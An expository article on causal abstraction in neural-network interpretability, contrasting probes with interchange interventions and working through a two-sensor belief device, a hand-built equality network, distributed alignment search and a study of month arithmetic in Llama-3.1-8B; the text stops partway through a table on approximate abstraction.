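# Causal abstraction as a test of whether an internal variable implements a world-model variable

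## What it means for an internal state to do the work of a world variable

Causal abstraction is a relation between two descriptions of the same system. The detailed description, such as a list of every unit and weight in a neural network, is the low-level system. The simpler description, which has only a few variables, is the high-level model. The high-level model abstracts the low-level system if changing a variable in the model and making the corresponding change inside the system lead to matching results. Researchers use this relation to test claims that a network tracks something outside itself, such as the position of a piece on a game board or the probability that a machine has broken down. A world-model variable is one that stands for a state of the world or for a belief about that state.

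The idea that a good controller must contain a model of its surroundings goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970. But good performance alone is weak evidence for such a model, so a test for one has to examine the system's internal states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

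### A device with two sensors

Suppose a machine may have broken down. Let W be 1 if it has and 0 if it has not, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. Two sensors report on W. Each report is right with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent. If both sensors read 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(W = 1 | 1, 1) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

Conflicting readings leave the probability at 0.5 in either order. Two readings of 0 lower it to 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06.

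A device receives two readings, R1 and R2, and either stops the machine or lets it run. Stopping the machine causes a loss, and leaving a broken machine running causes a larger one. The device minimizes expected loss by stopping the machine when the probability of a fault exceeds a threshold t, the ratio of the smaller loss to the larger. An operator sets t to 0.3 or 0.7. At 0.3, the best policy is to stop unless both readings are 0, and at 0.7, it is to stop only if both are 1.

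Inside the device is a register, B, which holds 0.94, 0.5 or 0.06 after the corresponding readings. Is B the device's belief that the machine has broken down? Someone who answers yes could mean that B carries the information, or that the device uses B, or that B affects the action in the way that a belief about the fault should. These claims can come apart, as three versions of the device show:

- In the wired device, the switch compares B with t.
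- In the unwired device, the switch follows a table that lists the right action for each combination of readings and threshold. Nothing reads B.
- In the half-wired device, the switch compares B with t when t is 0.7, and follows the table when t is 0.3.

All three write the same number to B and take the right action on all eight possible inputs (four pairs of readings, each with two thresholds).

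### What a probe can establish

A probe is a function that a researcher trains to read a variable's value off internal states, without intervening on them. Here B already holds the answer, so the probe succeeds perfectly on all three devices. This establishes that B carries the information. Harding (2023) shows in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's low average error on held-out examples guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the internal state and the property.

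Even this may reveal little about the device. The logarithm of the odds of a fault is 2(R1 + R2 − 1) × ln 4, so a linear function of the raw readings recovers it before the device has computed anything. For this reason, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input already yields it. A probe that scores well may also have found something other than the intended information. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of probes for truth in language models. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences. The probes had probably picked up some property that coincided with truth on the original sentences.

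A probe cannot show whether anything reads the register. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Its hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the weights from these units to the output are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit's value would not change the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, even though the word plays no role in how the pond behaves.

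Training does not always remove information that does nothing for performance. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contain shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' internal states with states from an image with a different count no longer changed the network's answer. This is partly due to the architecture, because the network takes its answer from a separate summary token, and a patch's state in the very last layer can no longer affect that token.

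Something similar happens in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into finer features of the model's internal state and then removed some of them. Closeness to the probe's direction was a poor guide to which features drove the model's behavior. Removing features chosen for both their closeness and how active they were flipped the behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for closeness alone.

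### Swapping one value for another

Testing whether B matters requires changing it. A causal model specifies the expected result. It consists of variables and a rule for computing each non-input variable from other variables. In the sensor problem, the inputs are R1, R2 and t. P is the probability of a fault, computed from R1 and R2, and A is "stop" if P exceeds t and "run" otherwise.

An intervention on P overrides the rule that sets its value. The experimenter chooses the value, whatever the readings were, and the rules after P work as before. On the interventionist view of causation, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

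In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the system on a source input and records the value of one internal variable, then runs the system on a base input with that variable set to the recorded value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this limits the test to values the system reaches on actual inputs. For instance, B never holds 0.6 in normal operation, so the test never sets it to 0.6, and the experimenter doesn't have to guess what the device should do with that value.

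Suppose a base input has readings 0, 0 and a threshold of 0.3. The probability of a fault is 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the machine runs. A source input has readings 1, 0, which give a probability of 0.5. In the causal model, setting P to 0.5 while keeping the base readings and threshold changes the action to "stop", because 0.5 exceeds 0.3. When we copy 0.5 into B in each device, the wired device stops the machine, as the model predicts. The other two let it run, because at this threshold their switches follow the table, and the table's entry for readings 0, 0 has not changed.

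With eight inputs there are 64 pairs of base and source. Working through them all gives the following.

| Device | Probe reads the probability off B | Some swap of B changes the action | Pairs on which device and model agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | always | yes | 64 of 64 |
| Half-wired | always | yes | 52 of 64 |
| Unwired | always | no | 40 of 64 |

The half-wired device is an awkward case because its register, B, affects the action only at the higher threshold. Harding's test for use degrades the information in an internal state and checks whether performance suffers. It would count B as used, because erasing B makes the device miss faults at the higher threshold. But a belief that the machine has broken down should affect the decision at both thresholds. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for this stronger condition, that the system must use the state in a role appropriate for belief.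 They add that the role is hard to test when nobody knows the system's goals. More true beliefs would help both a truthful speaker and a deceiver, but the two would say very different things. In the sensor device, the threshold t plays the role of a goal, and an experimenter who never varied it could not tell the half-wired device from the wired one.

The same problem occurs in a trained model, the counting network. Huang and Chang found that swapping a patch's state in the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes recovered the count there only poorly. But the answer did not reliably change to the value that swapping a total-count variable would produce. When they moved the state of a rectangle from an image with three shapes into an image with one, the answer rose to 2 in some layers and never reached 3. So the patch influences the count, but it does not function as a "total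 count" variable by itself.

The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes swapping internal states in a language model that was reasoning in writing and about to mention a candidate answer. The swaps largely changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention. Two controls support the reading that the state concerned the next mention. Swapping in a state from another mention of the same candidate left that candidate in place 98.2% of the time, and an arbitrary disturbance of equal size had almost no effect. However, the experiment was exploratory and set no bound on the effect in advance, so it cannot show that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state.

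### The state of the world and a belief about it

So far the variable has been P, the probability of a fault. The fault itself, W, is a different variable, and a register can match one without matching the other. If the machine has broken down, both sensors read 1 with probability 0.64, they disagree with probability 0.32, and both read 0 with probability 0.04. P can therefore take any of three values while W stays the same.

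The best possible probe for W that reads B is right 80% of the time. It is always right when both sensors are right, and right half the time when they disagree. Improving the register could not raise this accuracy, because the sensors limit it. A probe for P is right every time. A researcher who looked only for W might report a mediocre representation of the world and miss that the belief is represented perfectly.

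The standard of error differs too. Suppose the machine is working but both sensors read 1. B then holds 0.94, which is far from the truth but exactly what the evidence supports. If B held 0.94 after two readings of 0, it would be wrong as a belief, even if the machine were broken.

Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation a third criterion for representation, alongside information and use, because misrepresentation should help explain a system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this criterion out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant in the case of truth, since a system that can tag a claim as true can also tag it wrongly. For the sensor device, it seems more useful to ask what would count as an error, because the answer shows whether a claim is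 about W or about P.

Beliefs also change in a characteristic way. After a single reading of 1 the probability is 0.8. A second reading of 1 raises it to 0.94, and a reading of 0 returns it to 0.5. A register that tracked the belief over time would have to change in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require this of language models, partly because methods for measuring a model's beliefs over time are still immature.

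### Four questions for the cases

The wired device matches its model exactly because its designer built it to. It is less clear whether systems that learn from data ever do. Li and colleagues note that networks rarely compute even their own task perfectly, and they accept approximate equality as evidence for a world model that explains part of a network's behavior.

That raises the question of how much error to tolerate. The half-wired device agrees with the model on 81% of swaps, which is less impressive than it may sound because a register that is never read scores 62.5%. The average also hides the fact that all the failures occur at the lower threshold, where the model's prediction fails on 12 of 32 swaps.

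A third question is whether the answer is unique. Suppose the wired device stored the number of sensors that read 1, and the switch compared that count with a suitable cutoff for each threshold. The counts 0, 1 and 2 correspond one to one with 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94, so every swap would give the same result, and the swaps couldn't show whether the register holds a belief or a tally. Better sensors would distinguish the two. If the sensors were right 90% of the time, two readings of 1 should give a belief of 0.99 instead of 0.94, but the tally would still be 2.

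The last question concerns modularity, the separateness of parts. The wired device is modular in four ways: an experimenter can set B without disturbing t, B is a distinct physical part, B has its own mechanism that computes it, and this small world model is separate from the goal that t expresses. The designer built in all four. In a system without a designer, it is an open question how many of them a successful swap test establishes.

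## An equality circuit in a hand-built network

In the sensor device, one register held one number, so it was obvious which part of the machine to compare with the model's variable. A neural network may spread one quantity over several units, and many units may have no counterpart in the model. A definition of causal abstraction therefore has to specify which changes inside the network correspond to which changes in the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate their definitions with a small network they built by hand to carry out a known procedure.

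The network takes two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, two diamonds and two smiling faces get "yes". A diamond with a square and a smile with a frown also get "yes". Two diamonds and a smile with a frown get "no". David Premack introduced a well-known version of the task in 1983, and psychologists use it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees succeed, but only with some symbolic help.

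### The circuit and the network

The high-level model is a circuit with seven binary variables. A1 and A2 describe the first pair, and A3 and A4 the second. The other three follow these rules:

- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

If A3 and A4 record the expressions on two faces, B2 stands for whether the expressions are the same, which is a fact about the world.

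Correct answers would not show that a system computes B1 and B2. With binary inputs, the answer is "yes" exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1s. A device that counted the 1s would get all 16 input combinations right without comparing the members of either pair.

The network takes the same four inputs, x1 to x4, and passes them through two hidden layers. Its hidden units apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer has four units:

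h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive, and their sum is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. Call this sum p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair q. The second layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

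y = |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q.

A positive y counts as "no", and anything else as "yes".

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, y would be 1.98 for two mismatched pairs, and the network would wrongly output "no". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for a larger version of the network, with 1 − ε in place of 0.99.

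### One swap at both levels

In this example, the base input is (0, 0, 1, 0). Only its first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input, (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no".

The base input gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, and the source input gives B1 = 0. Setting B1 to 0 while keeping the base input makes B1 and B2 equal, so C changes from 0 to 1.

In the network, units h1 and h2 correspond to B1. The first layer holds (0, 0, 1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0, 0, 0) on the source input. Copying the first two values from source to base produces (1, 0, 1, 0). Now p and q are both 1, y falls from 0.01 to −1.98, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the circuit predicts. The answer to both original inputs was "no", so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

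The table shows that every other swap agrees too. Everything after the first layer depends only on p and q, and swapping either pair's units, or both pairs', always leaves p and q at 0 or 1.

### Exact transformation

The general definition compares two routes to the same result. Let L be the low-level system and H the high-level model. L_i is the system under an intervention i, which here includes the choice of input, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values that its variables then take. One function, τ, converts a list of low-level values into a list of high-level values. Another, ω, converts a low-level intervention into a high-level one. H is an exact transformation of L if

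τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set.

For the swap above, i sets the input to (0, 0, 1, 0) and holds h1 at 1 and h2 at 0. The left side of the equation runs the network with these settings and then reads off the high-level values B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. The right side first converts i into a high-level intervention, which sets the same input and holds B1 at 0, and then runs the circuit, with the same result. The equation covers intermediate variables as well as the output, so the network would have failed the definition if changing h1 and h2 had also changed B2, even if the output had been right.

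Two conditions on ω complete the definition. First, every high-level intervention in the chosen set must be the counterpart of at least one low-level intervention, so that each of the model's predictions can be tested against the system. Second, ω must preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention includes everything another does, the same must hold of their counterparts. This lets an experimenter set one variable, then a second, and still find matching results at both levels.

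Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced exact transformations for models with random noise, where the two routes must give the same probability distribution. The equation above is the version for systems without noise. They illustrate a failure with total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a single cause of heart disease. Raising it increased the disease in some trials and reduced it in others. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, with HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so a model that contains only the total cannot correctly predict the effect of raising it.

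The variable B1 also merges two states of h1 and h2, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different". This is harmless because the rest of the network uses only the sum of h1 and h2, which is 1 in both cases.

### Separate groups of units

Exact transformation is too permissive. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose only one set of background conditions has positive probability in each model, and the only allowed "intervention" is to do nothing. Each model then ends up in a single state. If τ sends every state of one model to the final state of the other, the equation holds trivially, because no real intervention has tested it.

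Requiring a match under every probability distribution removes this case but leaves another. Consider two models, one in which X1 determines X2 and another in which the two variables have no causal connection. If an experimenter sets X1 in the first model and sets both variables to the same value in the second, the results always agree. This is because ω pairs setting X1 with setting both X1 and X2, which supplies the causal link that the second model lacks. Beckers and Halpern address this by letting τ determine ω. A low-level intervention then corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly the states compatible with the high-level one.

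Even then, the high-level variables may not be separately adjustable. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100-by-100 pixel grid with two high-level variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Both summarize the picture well, but the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. An experimenter can set both counts together, within limits, but cannot set one freely and leave the other unchanged.

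Constructive abstraction rules this out. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and the values within a group determine the value of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Beckers and Halpern explicitly defined this kind of clustering for causal models, but the idea of clustering variables is much older. Geiger and colleagues trace it back at least to a 1961 paper by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando.

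For the hand-built network, the groups are as follows.

| Circuit variable | Network variables | How to read off its value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | x1 to x4, one each | copy it |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if both are 0, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if both are 0, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 0 if y is positive, otherwise 1 |
| none | the second hidden layer | ignore it |

Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any abstraction of this kind. Together, they turn this network into the equality circuit. The first operation drops the second hidden layer and connects the first layer directly to the output. The second treats h1 and h2 as a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and does the same with h3 and h4. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different".

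In their version of the definition, an intervention must set a whole group at once. Setting only h1 to 0 has no counterpart in the circuit. It changes the outcome whenever x1 is larger than x2, but it leaves B1 undetermined because h2 could still be 0 or 1. Beckers and Halpern run into the same problem in a model of a falling object, where mass, height and velocity together determine the kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass alters both energies but doesn't set either, since every combination of energies is still possible. They therefore allow only interventions that set all three quantities.

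Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction "strong" if τ determines ω and every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction has a separate group for each variable. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that lack these separate groups.

### Where the match breaks down

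So far, every input has been 0 or 1. The network would also accept 0.3 or 200, and the circuit extends naturally to such inputs, with "same" meaning exactly equal. But the match does not extend with it. If the first pair has the larger difference, then

y = (p − q) − 0.99p − 0.99q = 0.01p − 1.99q,

which is positive when p is more than 199 times q. Take the input (200, 0, 1, 0). Neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". But p is 200 and q is 1, which makes y equal to 0.01, and the network outputs "no".

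A swap can expose this even when the network is right about both inputs. Suppose the difference in each pair is 1 in the base input and 200 in the source. The network correctly outputs "yes" for both. Copying the source's h1 and h2 into the base run changes p to 200 while q stays at 1, so the network outputs "no", although the circuit predicts "yes".

On real-valued inputs, then, the network checks whether one difference is more than 199 times the other, instead of testing for equality as the circuit does. This could be an advantage with noisy inputs, because a pair that differs by 0.001 would count as matching when the other pair differs by 1.

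The result still holds for binary inputs, but the failure means that a claim of abstraction is incomplete until someone specifies the inputs and interventions it covers. Rubenstein and colleagues make the set of allowed interventions part of the causal model. In one of their examples, a person can remove either of two light bulbs but has no access to the switch, so the model includes interventions that turn a bulb off but none that turn it on.

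Geiger and colleagues also specify the domain of their larger network. It compares triangles, squares and pentagons, each encoded as a fixed pair of numbers. There are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for a single swap, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for swaps of both equality variables. They supply code that confirms the match. With their encodings, the largest difference between two distinct shapes is about 1.24 times the smallest, far below the ratio of 199. As with the sensor device's register, intermediate values that no input produces lie outside the domain.

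### Two bits stored at an angle

The hand-built network keeps B1 and B2 in separate units, which training gives a network no particular reason to do. Suppose another network stores the two bits in a pair of neurons as follows:

n1 = (B1 + B2) / √2

n2 = (B2 − B1) / √2

Geometrically, this rotates the point (B1, B2) by 45 degrees. Later layers undo the rotation and compare the bits.

| B1 | B2 | n1 | n2 |
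|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Neither neuron can serve as B1 or B2. When n1 is 0.71, one bit is 1, but it could be either. When n2 is 0, the bits could both be 0 or both be 1. So the equality circuit is not a constructive abstraction of this network as it stands.

In the earlier swap, the base input has the bits (1, 0) and the source input has (0, 1). Replacing B1 should give (0, 0) and the answer "yes". But n1 is 0.71 on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. Swapping n2 produces (0.71, 0.71), the code for (0, 1), which flips both bits and leaves the answer as "no".

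The swap succeeds along the rotated axes. Define two new variables:

u1 = (n1 − n2) / √2

u2 = (n1 + n2) / √2

These equal B1 and B2. On the base input, u1 is 1 and u2 is 0. On the source input, u1 is 0. Setting u1 to 0 and leaving u2 unchanged gives (0, 0). Converting back gives n1 = 0 and n2 = 0, so changing one high-level variable has changed both neurons, and the answer changes to "yes".

A re-description of this kind is a translation. It uses an invertible function, called an alignment map, to turn the old variables into new ones. The rules for the new variables come from converting their values back into the old description, applying the old rules, and converting the result forward again. Because the map is invertible, no information is lost, and Geiger and colleagues prove that every translation is an exact transformation. A high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a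 system if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that system. The equality circuit is an abstraction-under-translation of the rotated network.

To set the translated variable u1 to a value c, an experimenter must change n1 to (n1 + n2)/2 + c/√2 and n2 to (n1 + n2)/2 − c/√2. These new values depend on what the neurons would otherwise have held, so the intervention does not fix either neuron at a constant. Geiger and colleagues call operations that rewrite a system's rules in this way "interventionals". They require the ones they use to behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Setting u1 and u2 must give the same result in either order, and setting u1 a second time must override the first. This makes u1 and u2 modular in the sense that each can be set separately, but they are not separate physical parts, since each uses both neurons.

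The paper's example rotates two bits by 20 degrees, and the output is 1 only if both bits are 1. At this angle, each neuron takes four different values for the four combinations of bits, so a suitable probe could read both bits off either neuron alone. Swapping one neuron's value still doesn't have the same effect as swapping one bit. If the base bits are (0, 1) and the source bits are (1, 0), replacing the first bit should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. Replacing the first neuron instead leaves the recovered bits with a sum of about 1.77, and the output stays at 0 because the output unit requires a sum of exactly 2.

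### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these definitions to argue that a system implements a computational model only if the model is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They call this the "no computation without abstraction" principle. As stated, it gives only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't establish that the system implements the model.

Their case starts from a view shared by several philosophers, including David Chalmers, that to implement a computation is to mirror its causal structure. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had objected that if implementation required only that someone could pair a sequence of physical states with a sequence of computational states, almost any object would implement almost any computation. A causal condition is stricter because it also covers what would have happened if a state had been different.

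A second consideration is that explaining the network's answers by saying that it compares each pair, and then compares the results, implies a claim about what would happen if one of those results changed. If no intervention on the network bears that claim out, the explanation describes steps the network does not take. If the circuit is an abstraction-under-translation, every such change to the circuit has a counterpart that an experimenter could in principle make to the network, and the outcomes agree.

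Requiring a constructive abstraction of the original units, without any translation, would exclude the network with the rotated bits, even though that network recovers both bits and compares them just as the circuit does. It would also exclude trained networks that match the equality circuit only after a rotation.

The principle does not address meaning. Some philosophers hold that there is, in Jerry Fodor's phrase, "no computation without representation", and Geiger, Harding and Icard allow for this further requirement. They think the content in the equality example can come from the causal role. If the inputs x3 and x4 stand for two facial expressions, then h3 and h4 together represent whether the expressions are the same. These units meet Harding's three criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation. For example, if both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets h3 to 1,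 the network treats the expressions as different, and if the first pair matches, it wrongly outputs "no".

The main reason for caution about the converse is that a translation can be any invertible function. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No other variable depends on D1. A translation can still turn this circuit into the equality circuit by keeping D1 as B1 and defining B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. To set B1 to 1, the experimenter then has to fix D1 at 1 and also replace D2's rule with one that compares only A3 and A4. This seems closer to adding a step to the circuit's procedure than to adjusting one it already has, and Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves doubt that the equality procedure explains this circuit's success well.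 It is a further question whether some restriction on translations would make the condition sufficient as well.

Suppose a network behaves just like the hand-built one, except that it gives the wrong result for one input. Under the necessary condition, it strictly no longer implements the equality circuit, but a modified circuit in which the rule for B2 contains an exception for that input. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, but they grant that the original circuit may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and because the larger system may treat the odd result as a mistake and tend to correct it. Writing every mistake into the model also leaves no room for misrepresentation, since B2 then always has the value it should have. Calling the odd result an error therefore means preferring a model that fits the network slightly less well.

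## Trained networks that match a model only in part

Training only rewards right answers, so a network trained on the equality task might compute B1 and B2 as the hand-built one does, solve the task in another way, or follow the circuit on only some inputs.

### Searching for a rotation

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small three-layer networks on the equality task, representing each object as a vector of random numbers. The networks answered perfectly, even for new objects. To find out whether they computed B1 and B2, the researchers first tried pairing each variable with a group of neighboring neurons. They scored each pairing by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested base and source pairs on which the network and circuit give the same answer after matching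 swaps. The best pairing scored 0.60. This is a poor result if half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, because a network whose answer never changed would then score 0.5.

But a network can hold both variables without keeping either in neurons of its own, as the two bits stored at an angle showed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such variables by training a rotation. For one variable, it works as follows:

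1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable to occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations in that layer.
3. Replace the first k rotated values of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's answer with the high-level model's answer after the matching swap.
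6. Adjust the rotation to reduce the disagreement, and repeat with other pairs.

Only the rotation changes during this training. The network and the high-level model stay fixed.

If b and s are the base and source activations, and the columns of a matrix R are the k chosen directions, steps 2 to 4 produce

b + R Rᵀ(s − b).

For the two bits stored at 45 degrees, with (0.71, −0.71) as the direction for B1, this formula reproduces the earlier swap.

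The other rotated dimensions keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the dimensions that belong to no variable as irrelevant to behavior. This is true only if every variable that affects behavior has its own subspace. In a test of B1 alone, the remaining dimensions must still carry B2.

These are the scores for B1 and B2 together in networks with 16 units per layer. Each of the two neuron-based rows has a single result for the whole experiment.

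| How the variables were located | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best groups of neighboring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DAS, 1 dimension per variable | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 2 dimensions per variable | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The match appears only in the first layer, presumably because later layers have already begun to combine the two equalities into an answer. The scores somewhat overstate the match, since Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation.

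They also checked that DAS does not find every variable it is used to search for. When they searched for a variable that records the identity of the first object, the scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. They could not find that identity inside the subspace for B1 either, which suggests that the network stores the relation without the objects.

In a second experiment, BERT, a language model, had to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match to a model with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But the subspace for the word relation split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT had apparently stored the two words there but not yet compared them. DAS can therefore give a perfect score for a relation even when the network has stored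 only the information needed to compute it.

As a further control, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. The DAS score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large network contains random structure that the search can exploit, and the search has far more freedom when alignment maps are not limited to rotations.

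Later work reduced the manual effort. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of DAS that learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) returns to the equality task with a method that compares the effects of many candidate swaps and combines the most promising ones. The method found accurate and compact interventions on neurons, with no learned rotation. This weakens the 2023 finding that no neuron-based match exists. The table above also weakens it, because the neurons closest to the rotation beat the best result of the brute-force search. However, the new interventions may change several neurons by different fractions of the distance from base to source, so they are not always plain swaps of separate groups. In a language model, the same method can also be used to choose where DAS searches, which cut DAS's running time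 about twentyfold with little loss of accuracy.

### Adding months in a language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama might move six steps around that circle. It might instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

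The researchers studied months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For each task they trained separate subspaces for the starting value, the offset and the result, at the last token of the prompt and at successive points in the network. The subspaces had up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and sums. In one swap, the base prompt is "two months after April" and the source prompt is "six months after October". Replacing only the starting month should change the answer to December, two months after October.

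For the three calendar tasks, swaps of the starting value and of the offset succeeded over 95% of the time just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Right after that block, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the result succeeded nearly 100% of the time. So something in layer 18 combines the inputs. For ordinary sums, the inputs were harder to separate there, and the score was about 60%.

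These swaps show where the computation happens but not what the subspace holds. If the source answer is September, swapping the result should produce September whether the subspace holds the month, the number 9 or the number 21. To distinguish these, Feucht and colleagues copied states between tasks. When they moved the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama tended to answer 14, the sum of 8 and 6. Counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, over 60% of transfers from months gave the predicted sum, and none gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. In the other direction, copying the state from an addition prompt into a calendar question gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in every task. For months, the rate was about the same as Llama's accuracy without intervention.

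Two further results support the addition hypothesis. Probes could not reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had emerged. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that block, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers. None has the period of 12 expected for a cycle of months.

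### Worst-case and average error

Exact transformation only distinguishes a perfect match from a failure. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how large the failure is. They keep the two routes to a high-level result, one through the system and one through the model, and take the distance d between the results:

error(i) = d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))).

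In their basic definition, H is an approximate abstraction of L with error α if error(i) is at most α for every allowed intervention on every input. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

The distance depends on what the researcher cares about. Someone who needs the model to predict height but not gender can leave errors about gender out of the distance. The distance must also compare high-level states, because a small change in the system can have a large effect at the high level. For example, changing the hand-built network's weight of −0.99 to −1.01 moves its output by at most 0.04 on binary inputs, but makes the answer wrong whenever exactly one pair matches.

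An example from the general theory of Geiger and colleagues shows how much it matters which measure summarizes a model's error. The system adds whole numbers, and the high-level model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 + 25, the system's answer is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the model gives 10 + 20 = 30. The model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and is otherwise exact. If all last digits are equally likely, the model is wrong 45% of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a worst-case error of 10.

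Beckers and colleagues also define measures that use probability. One averages the error over inputs but still uses the worst intervention. Another measures only how often the error exceeds some limit, for cases where small errors do no harm. A third accounts for the many low-level versions that one high-level intervention can have, some more likely than others. For example, heating a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes that very unlikely, so that version should count for little.

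The half-wired sensor device illustrates the difference. Its register matters only at the higher threshold. Let the error be 1 if the device and the model take different actions and 0 if they take the same action. Let all eight inputs be equally likely.

| Measure | Error of the half-wired device |
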